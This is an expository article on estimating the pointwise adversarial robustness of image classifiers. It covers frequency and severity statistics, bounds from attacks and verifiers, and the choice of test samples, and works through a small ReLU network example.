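# Estimating the Pointwise Adversarial Robustness of Classifiers from Samples

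## What pointwise robustness is and how it is averaged over inputs

The pointwise robustness of a classifier at an input is the distance from that input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. If the distance is small, a small change to the input can change the label, and for images the change is often too slight for a person to notice. To describe a whole classifier, researchers compute or approximate this distance for each input in a sample, then take some form of average.

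Ordinary accuracy does not reveal these distances. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report on a neural network that correctly labels 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The same network gets 0% right when an attacker may shift every pixel value by up to 8/255 of its full range.

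### Scores, margins and distances

A classifier f is a function that takes an input x, a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so x is a list of 3,072 numbers. A neural network usually computes a score for every class, often called a logit, and returns the class with the highest score.

The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. As the input changes, the label stays the same as long as the original class still has the highest score. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) states the test for robustness in terms of the smallest value, over all permitted changes to the input, of the correct class's score minus any other class's score. If that value is positive, no permitted change causes an error.

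A margin is not a distance. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes every margin ten times larger, but it doesn't change any labels, so every distance to a label change stays the same.

Layers of simple units compute the scores. Each unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result z. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max{z, 0}. A ReLU is active when it passes a positive z through unchanged and inactive when it replaces a negative z with 0. As long as no unit switches between these states, the scores of a ReLU network are linear functions of the input.

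Two measures of distance between inputs are widely used. The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two can differ greatly. Adding 1 to each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture gives a change with an L-infinity norm of 1 and an L2 norm of about 55, while adding 55 to only one number gives a change with a norm of 55 under both measures. Robustness under one norm is a poor guide to robustness under another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that a model may withstand changes spread thinly over the whole input and still be much weaker against changes to a few pixels.

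### The distance to the nearest label change

The definitions that follow are those of Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, who used the L-infinity norm. They call f (x, ε)-robust if every input within distance ε of x gets the same label as x. The pointwise robustness of f at x is then

ρ(f, x) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : f is not (x, ε)-robust }.

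"Inf" is the infimum, the largest number that no member of the set falls below. A plain minimum would not always exist. Suppose the input is a single number, and f labels everything up to and including 3 as A and everything above 3 as B. Starting from x = 0, a change of exactly 3 still gives A, whereas 3.1, 3.01 and 3.001 all give B. There is no smallest change that works, but 3 is the infimum, so ρ = 3. (If f gives every input the same label, the set is empty and ρ is infinite.)

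The same quantity has several names. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues use the critical ε, the largest change under which the label provably stays correct. Others use the minimum adversarial distortion, the smallest change that produces an error. In theory the two differ only by an indistinguishably small amount, though Bosman and colleagues restrict the critical ε to inputs that the network already classifies correctly.

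An adversarial example is a slightly changed input that receives a different label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers compare the new label with one of three others: the classifier's own label for the original input, the correct label of the original input, or the correct label of the changed input. Pointwise robustness uses the first comparison, so it can be computed without knowing the correct label. It also doesn't distinguish correct classifications from mistakes, so a misclassified input has a large ρ if the classifier gives all nearby inputs the same label.

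All three comparisons agree if the classifier was right about the original input and the change is too small to alter the correct answer. The second condition seems to hold for the changes that researchers usually allow in images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest training image of another class. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the smallest L-infinity distance was 0.220, about seven times the customary limit of 0.031. This evidence is indirect, since it covers only images in the dataset, but it suggests that changes within the limit do not alter the correct answer.

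### Adversarial frequency and adversarial severity

To get from single inputs to a whole classifier, Bastani and colleagues assume that inputs come from some probability distribution D, and fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change that the evaluation considers. They then define two statistics. The adversarial frequency is the probability that a random input has a label change within the budget:

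φ(f, ε) = Pr [ ρ(f, x) ≤ ε ], with x drawn from D.

The adversarial severity is the average distance for those inputs alone:

μ(f, ε) = E [ ρ(f, x) | ρ(f, x) ≤ ε ], with x drawn from D.

The condition after the bar leaves out inputs whose robustness exceeds ε. The paper's reasoning is that changes up to size ε should be harmless, so once an input withstands all of them, any further robustness does not matter. The paper's experiments use ε = 20 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

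Nobody can compute a probability over all possible images, so both statistics need estimates from a sample X of independent draws from D:

φ̂(f, ε, X) = (number of x in X with ρ(f, x) ≤ ε) / (number of x in X)

μ̂(f, ε, X) = (sum of ρ(f, x) over the x in X with ρ(f, x) ≤ ε) / (number of such x)

Suppose a sample of five inputs has ρ = 3, 8, 15, 25 and 40, and let ε = 20. Three of the five distances are at most 20, so the estimated frequency is 3/5, or 60%. The estimated severity is the mean of those three distances, (3 + 8 + 15)/3 = 8.67. The inputs with distances 25 and 40 count only in the denominator of the frequency. If all five distances exceeded 20, the estimated frequency would be 0 and the estimated severity would be undefined (0/0).

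A smaller μ is worse, because it means that the label changes are closer to the inputs. When Bastani and colleagues write of "high" severity, they mean a low μ.

A classifier can do well on one statistic and badly on the other. Suppose one classifier has distances 17, 18, 19, 19 and 20 on the five inputs. Its frequency is 100%, the worst possible, but its severity is 18.6 because every failure needs nearly the whole budget. Another has distances 1, 30, 35, 40 and 50. It fails on only one input in five, but a perturbation of size 1 is enough to cause that failure, so its severity is 1. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important in most cases, since a classifier with a low frequency is robust most of the time, and they use severity to separate classifiers with similar frequencies. That seems right as a default. Someone who worries more about accidental noise than about a determined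 attacker might still prefer the first classifier, if the noise rarely comes close to the full budget.

Both statistics depend on ε. For the original five inputs, ε = 10 gives a frequency of 40% and a severity of 5.5, and ε = 30 gives 80% and 12.75. Changing ε can also change which of two classifiers looks better. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) tested CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways. They counted an image as a failure if the network got it wrong after some change of size at most ε. At ε = 1/255, a network from adversarial training (training on attacked images) failed on 38% of images and a network trained with a "robust loss" failed on 43%. At ε = 8/255, the adversarially trained network did worse, failing on 92% of images compared with 73% for the other. When Scionis and colleagues (2026)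 moved ε away from the reference value of a public leaderboard, all ten of their ImageNet models shifted by at least two places in the ranking under the L-infinity norm. Both groups recommend plotting the result for every ε instead of choosing one.

An older statistic does not use a cut-off ε. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, average the distance to a label change over all inputs, which gives 91/5 = 18.2 for the five inputs. Inputs that are already far from a label change can dominate this mean. If the 40 becomes 400, the mean rises to 90.2, while φ and μ at ε = 20 stay the same. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, call this plain mean "adversarial severity", so severities from different papers may not be comparable.

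### How frequency relates to robust accuracy

Most publications report robust accuracy rather than φ or μ. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. It is similar to 1 − φ, but it also requires the label to be correct. Yang and colleagues call a classifier "robust" at an input if its label stays constant throughout the ball of radius ε, and "astute" there if the label is constant and correct.

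So, leaving aside inputs that sit at a distance of exactly ε,

1 − φ = Pr [ ρ(f, x) > ε ]

robust accuracy = Pr [ ρ(f, x) > ε and f(x) is correct ].

Robust accuracy is never greater than 1 − φ. The gap between them is the share of inputs to which the classifier gives a wrong label that no change within the budget can alter. In the five-input example, 1 − φ is 40%, but if the classifier mislabels the input with ρ = 40, robust accuracy is 20%.

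The gap cannot exceed the ordinary error rate, so it hardly matters for an accurate classifier, but it can be large for a bad one. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that always answers "positive" never changes its label, so φ = 0, yet it is wrong half the time and its robust accuracy is 50%. The classifier that follows the stripes perfectly makes no ordinary errors, but every input has a stripe edge within ε, so φ = 1 and its robust accuracy is 0%. A φ of zero is therefore no evidence that a classifier is good, and φ should be reported together with ordinary accuracy.

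Bosman and colleagues raise a different objection to robust accuracy, which also applies to φ. Two networks can have the same robust accuracy even if most inputs of one withstand changes barely larger than ε and the inputs of the other withstand much larger ones. Reporting μ as well does not distinguish the two networks, because μ is computed only from distances below ε. Bosman and colleagues prefer to report the whole distribution of distances.

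### Two separate problems

The estimators assume that X is a suitable set of inputs and that ρ is known at each of them. If X does not resemble the inputs that matter, the estimate describes the wrong population, even if the distances are exact. If X is too small, the estimate has sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Errors in computing ρ do not shrink this way. For example, a method that overstates every distance by 50% will do so regardless of the sample size.

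The second problem is hard for neural networks of practical size, because showing that an adversarial example is the nearest one requires ruling out every closer input, and there are far too many to check. Evaluators therefore often have to use a bound on ρ instead of its exact value.

Finding an adversarial example gives an upper bound on ρ. If an input at distance 24 has a different label, then ρ is at most 24, and it may be less because the search may have missed a nearer one. The example shows only that one particular change flips the label, not that every change larger than 24 does, although *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) includes that stronger condition in its definition of the upper bound. If the estimator uses upper bounds in place of ρ, some inputs whose true distance is within the budget may appear to lie outside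 it. The estimated frequency is then either right or too low, and when it is too low, the classifier looks more robust than it is. Scionis and colleagues observe that a high robust accuracy from an attack may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack.

A lower bound comes from a proof that no label change exists within some distance, and its error is in the opposite direction from an upper bound's. If the proof reaches only 19 but the true distance is 25, an evaluator who uses 19 with a budget of 20 counts a robust input as a failure. The frequency is then too high, and the classifier looks less robust than it is. With both kinds of bound, an evaluator can calculate a range that contains the sample's true frequency. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) treats robust accuracy in this way, as a number within an interval that narrows as the verification of each input improves.

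None of this holds for severity. The table shows the same five inputs with one possible set of upper bounds and one possible set of lower bounds.

| Distances in the estimator | Values | Frequency at ε = 20 | Severity at ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ρ | 3, 8, 15, 25, 40 | 60% | 8.67 |
| Upper bounds | 5, 8, 24, 25, 60 | 40% | 6.5 |
| Lower bounds | 3, 8, 15, 19, 30 | 80% | 11.25 |

The upper bounds make the classifier look better on frequency but worse on severity, because the input at 15 drops out of the average and only the two nearer ones remain. The lower bounds have the opposite effect. Severity can also shift the other way. For example, upper bounds of 10, 14, 19, 30 and 40 leave the frequency at 60% and raise the severity to 14.33. A severity computed from bounds may therefore be too high or too low, whereas the direction of the error in the frequency is always known.

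### A small network to work with

The methods for computing or bounding ρ are easier to follow on a network small enough to work through by hand. This one has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units, which are units between the input and the scores:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1)

There are two classes, A and B, and the score of A minus the score of B is

g = 5 − h1 − 2·h2.

Where g is positive the network answers A, and g is the margin. Where g is negative it answers B. The label therefore changes where g reaches 0. (At exactly 0 the scores tie, but thanks to the infimum it makes no difference to ρ which class wins the tie.)

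At the sample point (0, 0), the first unit's input is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, so it is active and h1 = 1. The second unit's input is 0 − 0 − 1 = −1, so it is inactive and h2 = 0. This gives g = 5 − 1 − 0 = 4, so the network outputs A with a margin of 4.

Distances are in the L-infinity norm, so the inputs within distance ε of the sample point fill a square with corners at (±ε, ±ε). We want to know how large the square can grow before it touches a point where g = 0. The margin of 4 is not enough to determine this, because g does not fall at a constant rate. As x1 increases from 0 with x2 fixed at 0, only the first hidden unit responds until x1 = 1, and g drops by 1 per unit of x1. Beyond x1 = 1 the second unit is also active, and g drops by 3 per unit. At (3, 0) the hidden units are h1 = 4 and h2 = 2, so g = 5 − 4 − 4 = −3 and the answer is B. The point (3, 0) is therefore an adversarial example, and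 its distance of 3 from the sample point gives a first upper bound on ρ.

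## Which inputs are used, and why usually held-out test data

In the small network, the starting point (0, 0) was arbitrary. Evaluating a real classifier requires a sample of starting points, and two samples can give different frequencies and severities even if every distance is exact. Most evaluators, including Bastani and colleagues, use the held-out test set. Its inputs have correct labels and come from the same source as the training data, but were not used in training.

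### Why training inputs make a classifier look better

The estimators of frequency and severity assume independent draws from the distribution D. Training inputs may also be independent draws from D, but the classifier has been trained to do well on them, so they may lie further from a label change than other inputs from D do.

This happens, for example, with a classifier that gives every input the label of the closest training input. If a training input is 10 away from the nearest training input with a different label, no change smaller than 5 can alter its label, because the changed input is still closer to where it started than to any differently labelled one. Every training input has a margin of this kind, but a new input may have very little, since it can fall almost exactly halfway between two training inputs with different labels.

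*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a problem in which the difference is extreme. Each input is a list of d numbers. The first d − 1 are +1 or −1 at random, and a hidden rule, chosen at random from all possible rules, assigns a label to each combination of them. Knowing the label of one combination therefore doesn't help predict the label of another. The last number is +δ or −δ, depending on the label, for some tiny δ. A classifier that uses only the last number is always right, but a change of size δ is enough to defeat it. A robust classifier has to learn the hidden rule, which it can only do one combination at a time.

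With 1,000 training inputs, the construction uses d = 17, which gives 2^16 = 65,536 combinations. The training inputs cover at most 1.5% of these. A robust classifier can do no better than chance on the rest, and by the theorem, its average robust accuracy on new inputs is below 51%. It could still reach 100% on the training inputs by memorising them.

Prach and Lampert find a milder version of this problem with real images. Networks with an architecture designed for robustness can fit their training images robustly and still do poorly on new ones. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), Prach and Lampert's measurements on CIFAR-10 imply that doubling the training set adds about 5% certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which a proof guarantees the right label under every allowed change.

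### The gap after adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to make the network robust at the training images in particular, so the network may be more robust there than at test images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that learning a robust classifier can take far more labelled data than learning an accurate one. *Does Order Matter* (2026) treats this as established, even for simple data models. Rice and colleagues (2020) described "robust overfitting", in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images after a certain point in adversarial training but falls on the test images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reproduces the effect on CIFAR-10 and finds it worse for large perturbation budgets such as 8/255 than for 2/255.

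Ordinary accuracy can miss this decline. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracks test images that were robust when the network was at its best but had lost their robustness by the end of training. The final network still labelled most of them correctly without perturbation, but a smaller perturbation was now enough to change the label.

In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a ten-step attack to measure robust accuracy on both training and test images for eight training methods, all applied to the same type of network.

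| Dataset | Budget (L-infinity) | Robust accuracy on test images | Training minus test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.3–61.9% | 2.9–10.4 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 32.1–37.3% | 3.1–15.7 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 43.6–47.9% | 8.7–19.7 points |

For the ImageNet method with the largest gap, test images give a robust accuracy of 44.5%, and training images would have given about 64%.

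Evaluating on training images can also rank methods in the wrong order. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the method that Luo and colleagues propose reaches 61.9% and an older method, CFA, reaches 57.9%. Adding each method's gap between training and test results gives 64.7% and 68.2% on the training images, so CFA would have ranked higher there.

The size of the gap also depends on the network. With VGG-16, an older architecture, the same eight methods had gaps of only 1.2 to 4.7 points on CIFAR-10. For the original network type, adding 50,000 artificial images to the training data narrowed the gap for some methods and widened it for others.

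### Twelve networks without a clear gap

Bosman and colleagues got a different result for conventional training. They used 12 fully connected ReLU networks for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. For each network they dropped the images it misclassified, which left 1,147 pairs of a network and a training image and 1,154 pairs of a network and a test image.

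They then used a complete verifier, a program that decides every robustness question correctly if it has enough time and memory, to find the critical ε of each image. They searched a grid of 200 values from 0.001 to 0.399, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and recorded the largest value at which the verifier proved robustness. The true critical ε is therefore normally less than 0.002 above the recorded value. In 61 of the 2,301 cases, time-outs or other errors left a wider range of possible values.

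Bosman and colleagues used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare training and test images. Each set of images has a curve showing, for every ε, the share of images whose critical ε is at or below it, and the test measures the largest vertical distance between the two curves. They found no significant difference at the usual 5% level for any of the 12 networks, and conclude that the distribution of critical ε values on a training set is enough to analyse a network's overall robustness.

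That conclusion goes further than the evidence. With 100 images in each set, the test detects a difference only if the curves are at least about 1.36 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.19 apart, or 19 percentage points. For the least accurate network, nn, only 80 training and 76 test images remained, so the threshold is nearly 22 points. Most of the gaps that Luo and colleagues measured would have been too small for this test to detect.

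As expected, the mean critical ε is lower on test images for 10 of the 12 networks, by roughly 3% to 11%, and equal for the other two. (A second table in the study gives slightly higher test means for two of the ten, which removes the difference for both.) These results are weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be, because all the networks share the same 200 images, and the 100 test images may happen to be slightly harder. Chance differences of this size do occur. For the network relu_9_200, the mean was 0.072 on the 100 training images and 0.067 on the test images, but it was also 0.067 on 400 other training images.

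Two features of the design may also hide a gap. First, all 100 test images in the study come from the first 5,000 images of MNIST's test set, which are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, according to MNIST's documentation. Second, the study removes misclassified images, which are the inputs on which a network does worst. This matters little for accurate MNIST networks, but the study also includes a network for GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German traffic signs, that classified 98 of 100 training images correctly and only 84 of 100 test images. Even if the remaining images had identical distances in both sets, this network's robust accuracy, counting the misclassified images, would be lower on the test set at every ε where some of the remaining images are still correctly classified.

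So the study rules out a very large gap for these 12 networks, but a gap of five or ten points remains possible. Test images are still the safer choice, and they take no more computation to evaluate.

### Differences between networks and between images

In the same data, the ranking of two networks depends on ε. On the training images, the network called net withstood every change up to ε = 0.012 on 100% of the images it classified correctly, compared with 93% for relu_4_1024. At ε = 0.04, relu_4_1024 did better, with 66% compared with 49% for net.

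Bosman and colleagues also tested whether the images that are most robust for one network are also the most robust for others. They compared each pair of networks' robustness rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation over all pairs was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. For one pair, relu_9_200 and relu_3_50, the correlation was 0.74 on training images and 0.27 on test images.

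Comparing the curves could not reveal this difference between training and test data, because two sets of images can have the same overall distribution of distances even if networks order the images more consistently in one set than in the other. Training on the same images plausibly makes networks order those images more similarly. If so, training affects distances at the training inputs, even where the averages barely change. The modest correlation on test images also means that an image that is fragile for one network may be fairly robust for another, so an evaluator can't use a small network to identify the images that are fragile for a large one.

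### Do the distances follow a known curve?

For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical ε values were compatible with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. If this held generally, an evaluator could save a lot of work by estimating the curve's two parameters from a modest sample and using them to calculate the frequency for any ε.

Failing to reject a log-normal curve with about 100 images is weak evidence that the distances follow one. When Bosman and colleagues used 400 images for five of the networks, the distances no longer passed the test. They attribute this to the test, which they consider too strict for large samples and for values on a grid. The grid may well contribute, but a larger sample also makes real departures easier to detect, and the distances may be only approximately log-normal.

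The smallest distances are a particular concern because they determine the frequency when ε is small. On training images, relu_9_200 has a mean critical ε of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038. A log-normal curve with these values puts fewer than one image in a million below 0.005. Yet the smallest recorded value among its 95 training images is 0.003, so that image's label changes at a distance of 0.005 or less, unless a time-out interrupted the search. One such image barely affects the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, because it moves the empirical curve by only about one percentage point.

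Bosman and colleagues retrained two of the MNIST architectures with two kinds of adversarial training, and none of the four resulting networks fitted a log-normal curve on test images. The results for traffic signs were mixed. The retrained MNIST networks were much more robust. For example, the mean critical ε of relu_4_1024 on test images rose from about 0.07 to 0.22 with one method and 0.29 with the other.

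As with conventional training, the study found no significant difference between training and test images for the adversarially trained networks. This result is even weaker evidence that no difference exists than the one for conventional training, because the verifier often ran out of time or memory. The critical ε remained uncertain for 66% to 85% of the test images in the adversarially trained, fully connected traffic-sign networks. For the fully connected CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, the verifier could not resolve a single query for more than half of the test images, and the researchers excluded the network from further analysis. The study therefore does not contradict the gaps that Luo and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

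### What to do with misclassified inputs

ρ depends only on the label the classifier assigns, so a misclassified input's distance is measured the same way as any other input's. Evaluators who compare with the correct label instead count that distance as 0, because the classifier already gets the input wrong. Bosman and colleagues exclude misclassified inputs.

The choice affects both statistics. In the earlier example with distances 3, 8, 15, 25 and 40, suppose the classifier mislabels the input at 40.

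| Treatment of the misclassified input | Frequency at ε = 20 | Severity at ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its distance of 40 | 3/5 = 60% | 8.67 |
| Count it as 0 | 4/5 = 80% | 6.5 |
| Leave it out | 3/4 = 75% | 8.67 |

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) reports results for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that classifies 84.2% of test images correctly without an attack and 49.4% under attack. Its failure rate under attack is therefore 50.6% of all test images. The same table lists an "attack success rate" of 41.3%, which is lower because it covers only the images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Someone who compared this 41.3% with another network's 50.6% failure rate over all test images might mistake the difference in denominators for a difference in robustness.

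Leaving out misclassified inputs also means that each network is tested on a different set of images, and a less accurate network on fewer of them. After one kind of adversarial training, relu_4_1024 had a mean critical ε of 0.29 and an accuracy of 78%. After the other kind, the mean was 0.22 and the accuracy 98%. The first version looks better by mean distance alone. But when errors are counted too, the second is about 20 points more accurate on unperturbed images, and the first is more accurate only under large perturbations. Under an attack with ε = 0.2, for example, the first classifies 68.0% of images correctly and the second 64.7%.

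All three treatments are acceptable, but a result is hard to interpret without knowing which one produced it. Counting misclassified inputs as 0 seems best for a single overall figure, because an error harms the user whether or not an attacker caused it. Keeping the classifier's own label and reporting accuracy separately makes sense for studying how far inputs are from a label change.

### Choosing a subset of the test set

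An attack can process all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, but exact verification is often too slow for that, so researchers choose a subset. Bosman and colleagues used the first 100 images for MNIST because an earlier verification study had done so. This makes results comparable across studies and prevents researchers from picking favourable images. It works well if the file is in random order, but if the file is sorted by class or difficulty, the first 100 images can be very unrepresentative. MNIST is a mild example, because the first half of its test set is easier than the second.

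A random subset avoids this problem. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, Bosman and colleagues drew 100 training and 100 test images at random and published the random seed so that others can draw the same images. They drew the GTSRB traffic signs class by class. With more than 40 classes, a plain random draw of 100 images would probably have missed some classes.

A classifier can be much more robust on some classes than on others, so it matters how many inputs are drawn from each class. Drawing by class can reduce chance variation, but an unweighted average estimates the overall frequency correctly only if the classes keep their natural proportions. Suppose 90% of all inputs belong to a class with a frequency of 30%, and the other 10% to a class with a frequency of 80%. The overall frequency is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 80% = 35%, but a subset with equal numbers from both classes gives 55%. The evaluator can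 correct this by weighting each class by its natural share, and should also report the two frequencies separately, because 35% describes neither class well.

A similar problem arises when the test set differs from the inputs the classifier will receive in use. Robust accuracy is sensitive to the input distribution, which *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) calls a critical finding of the field. Weighting can correct for a different mix of classes, but not for kinds of image that the test set lacks.

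Choosing inputs that are easy to verify can also bias the estimate. Bosman and colleagues refused to replace unsolved images with easier ones because the result would no longer describe images in general. Suppose that out of 100 inputs, an attack finds a label change within the budget for 40, a verifier proves 30 robust, and 30 remain undecided. The fraction of the sample with a label change within the budget is then between 40% and 70%. Dropping the undecided inputs gives 40/70 = 57%, which assumes that they resemble the others. They probably don't, because Bosman and colleagues found that queries are hardest when the budget ε is close to the distance at which the label changes. The undecided inputs therefore tend to be those whose distance is near the budget.

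Dropping undecided inputs can also distort a comparison between networks. In the experiments on nn, 3 queries timed out for the conventionally trained version, compared with 209 and 178 for the two adversarially trained ones. Dropping these inputs would therefore remove many more images from the evaluation of the more robust networks.

### Repeated use of one test set

A test set loses some of its value when people use it to make decisions about the classifier. If 20 networks all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, their scores on a random sample of 100 images will vary around 50% by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A researcher who tests all 20, picks the best and reports its score will get about 59% on average if the chance errors are independent. With 10,000 images, the average is about 51%. In practice the errors are not independent, because all the networks are tested on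 the same images. This reduces the upward bias but does not remove it unless the networks' errors are identical.

Because of robust overfitting, robust accuracy on new images often peaks before training ends, so researchers save the network at regular intervals and keep the best version. If they use test images to choose that version, the reported score is biased upwards. The same bias builds up more slowly across a field when many groups try out ideas on one public test set and publish those that score well.

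The usual remedy is to make all such decisions with a third set of images, called a validation set, and to use the test images only for the final measurement. Prach and Lampert, for example, used a validation set to choose the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments made during training.

Trying many attacks on the same test images doesn't cause this problem. An adversarial example gives a valid upper bound no matter how many attacks failed before it, so more attacks can only tighten the bounds.

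### Samples from generative models

A generative model learns to produce new inputs that resemble its training data. In principle, it can supply as many fresh images as an evaluator wants, which would solve the problems of small samples and repeated use. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) averages a guaranteed safe distance over generated images to estimate the mean over all the images the generative model can produce.

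If the inputs come from a generative model, the estimate describes that model's distribution instead of D. If the model rarely produces untidy or unusual images, the classifier will probably look more robust than it is, and generating more images won't correct this. A generative model may also produce close copies of its training images. If the classifier was trained on the same images, the evaluator is testing on something close to training data.

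Buzhinsky and colleagues use generative models to change the kind of perturbation as well. Such a model turns a short list of numbers into an image, and small changes to the list alter the image in more natural ways than small changes to its pixels. They measured how far the list had to change to cause an error, and found that this distance was more closely related to a classifier's ordinary accuracy than to its robustness to pixel changes. The distance is useful, but it is not an estimate of ρ in pixel space.

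*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2026) replaces the sample with a generative model. The model is an invertible network that transforms a simple distribution into an approximation of the data distribution. It maps the most probable region of the simple distribution exactly onto the most probable region of the learned one. Linear inequalities describe the first region, so a verifier can try to prove that no change within ε alters the label of any input in a learned region with, say, 90% of the probability.

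The answer is a yes or no for the whole region, so it doesn't show how common fragile inputs are or how fragile they are. A single fragile input is enough for a no. A yes also requires the classifier to give every input in the region the same label. The region is in one piece, so if it contained two labels, some of its inputs would be right next to a label change. This requirement is reasonable when modeling one class at a time, and Abu Zaid and colleagues tested the condition on the digit zero.

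Their checks show how hard it is to learn the right region. The model passed a test of how probability is spread from the centre outwards, but failed a test of symmetry. They conclude that the region covers the real zeros well but probably also includes some unrealistic images. If one of those is fragile, it could cause a "no" that has nothing to do with real inputs. Verification took only 3.7 seconds, about as long as checking 160 to 170 images separately. However, problems with the verifier limited this run to less than 1% of the intended region, and the classifier was a small two-layer network.

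### Deliberately weak inputs

Jung and Szyller instead create inputs, called canaries, at which they expect a classifier to be weak. In their main experiment, they chose the 500 CIFAR-10 training images (1%) that seemed closest to a label change according to a separate reference network. They replaced each correct label with the wrong class that the reference network scored highest, but left the images unchanged. They then trained a new network adversarially on the altered data. For each canary that the new network had learned to mislabel, they searched for a change of at most 8/255 that would restore the correct label.

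The network learned the false label for 67.4% of the canaries, and the search restored the correct label for 91.1% of those. An ordinary attack with the same budget succeeded on only 36.8% of the test images that the network classified correctly.

The 91.1% figure for canaries measures how often a small change undoes a wrong answer that the researchers planted, so it should not be read as the network's true failure rate. For typical images, the ordinary figure gives the rate at which a small change turns a right answer into a wrong one. A planted label conflicts with what the network learns from similar images, so it probably holds only in a small region around the canary.

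Another of their experiments supports this explanation. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, they chose canaries and false labels at random instead of looking for weak spots. The search restored the correct label for 52.3% of the learned canaries, compared with 64.3% when they chose canaries and labels carefully. The ordinary attack succeeded on 38.8% of test images, so about half of the difference between the 64.3% rate and the ordinary rate was present even with random choices.

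Canaries do reveal places where a label change is close, and Jung and Szyller argue that they also expose differences between training methods that are not visible in robust accuracy. With 1% canaries, standard adversarial training, MART (another variant) and TRADES all have a robust accuracy between 49.8% and 52.7%, but the networks reverted to the correct label on 91.1%, 88.6% and 64.3% of the canaries they had learned. However, they had learned 67.4%, 80.6% and 98.0% of the false labels, so the network that learned the most also reverted least often. TRADES may have done better because its network is more robust at its weak points, or only because it memorises false labels more firmly.

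## Computing the distance exactly, and why it becomes intractable

For the small network, the point (3, 0) gave only an upper bound of 3 on ρ. Checking closer points one by one cannot establish the exact value. But a ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and the nearest label change on each piece is easy to find, so an exact method can check the pieces instead. This becomes intractable when there are too many pieces to check.

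### A label as a list of constraints

Bastani and colleagues write the statement "the network gives input x the label ℓ" as a list of constraints, with a variable for every value that the network computes. A weighted sum is already a linear equation. A ReLU with input z and output h is not, so it needs an either-or condition:

(z < 0 and h = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and h = z).

The label adds one linear inequality for each other class, which requires the score of ℓ to be at least as high as that class's score. (A tie therefore counts for both labels. This affects the distance only if two scores can meet without crossing.)

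For the small network and the label B, the full list is

z1 = x1 + x2 + 1

z2 = x1 − x2 − 1

(z1 < 0 and h1 = 0) or (z1 ≥ 0 and h1 = z1)

(z2 < 0 and h2 = 0) or (z2 ≥ 0 and h2 = z2)

5 − h1 − 2·h2 ≤ 0

−ε ≤ x1 ≤ ε and −ε ≤ x2 ≤ ε.

The last line keeps the input within L-infinity distance ε of (0, 0), and ρ is the smallest ε for which some set of values satisfies every line. With more than two classes, the evaluator solves one such problem for each label other than the original (nine for a CIFAR-10 image) and takes the smallest result.

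Only the either-or conditions are nonlinear, and they become linear once we fix which units are active. An active unit has z ≥ 0 and h = z, and an inactive one has z ≤ 0 and h = 0. The problem is then a linear program, in which we minimise a linear quantity (here ε) subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard algorithms solve linear programs quickly.

An activation pattern specifies whether each unit is active or inactive. A network with k ReLU units has up to 2^k patterns, and ρ is the smallest distance that any of the linear programs yields.

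### Solving the small network

With two units there are four patterns.

| First unit | Second unit | g under this pattern | Nearest point with g ≤ 0 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 4 − x1 − x2 | (2, 2) | 2 |
| Active | Active | 6 − 3·x1 + x2 | (1.5, −1.5) | 1.5 |
| Inactive | Active | 7 − 2·x1 + 2·x2 | (1.25, −2.25) | 2.25 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 5 | None | None |

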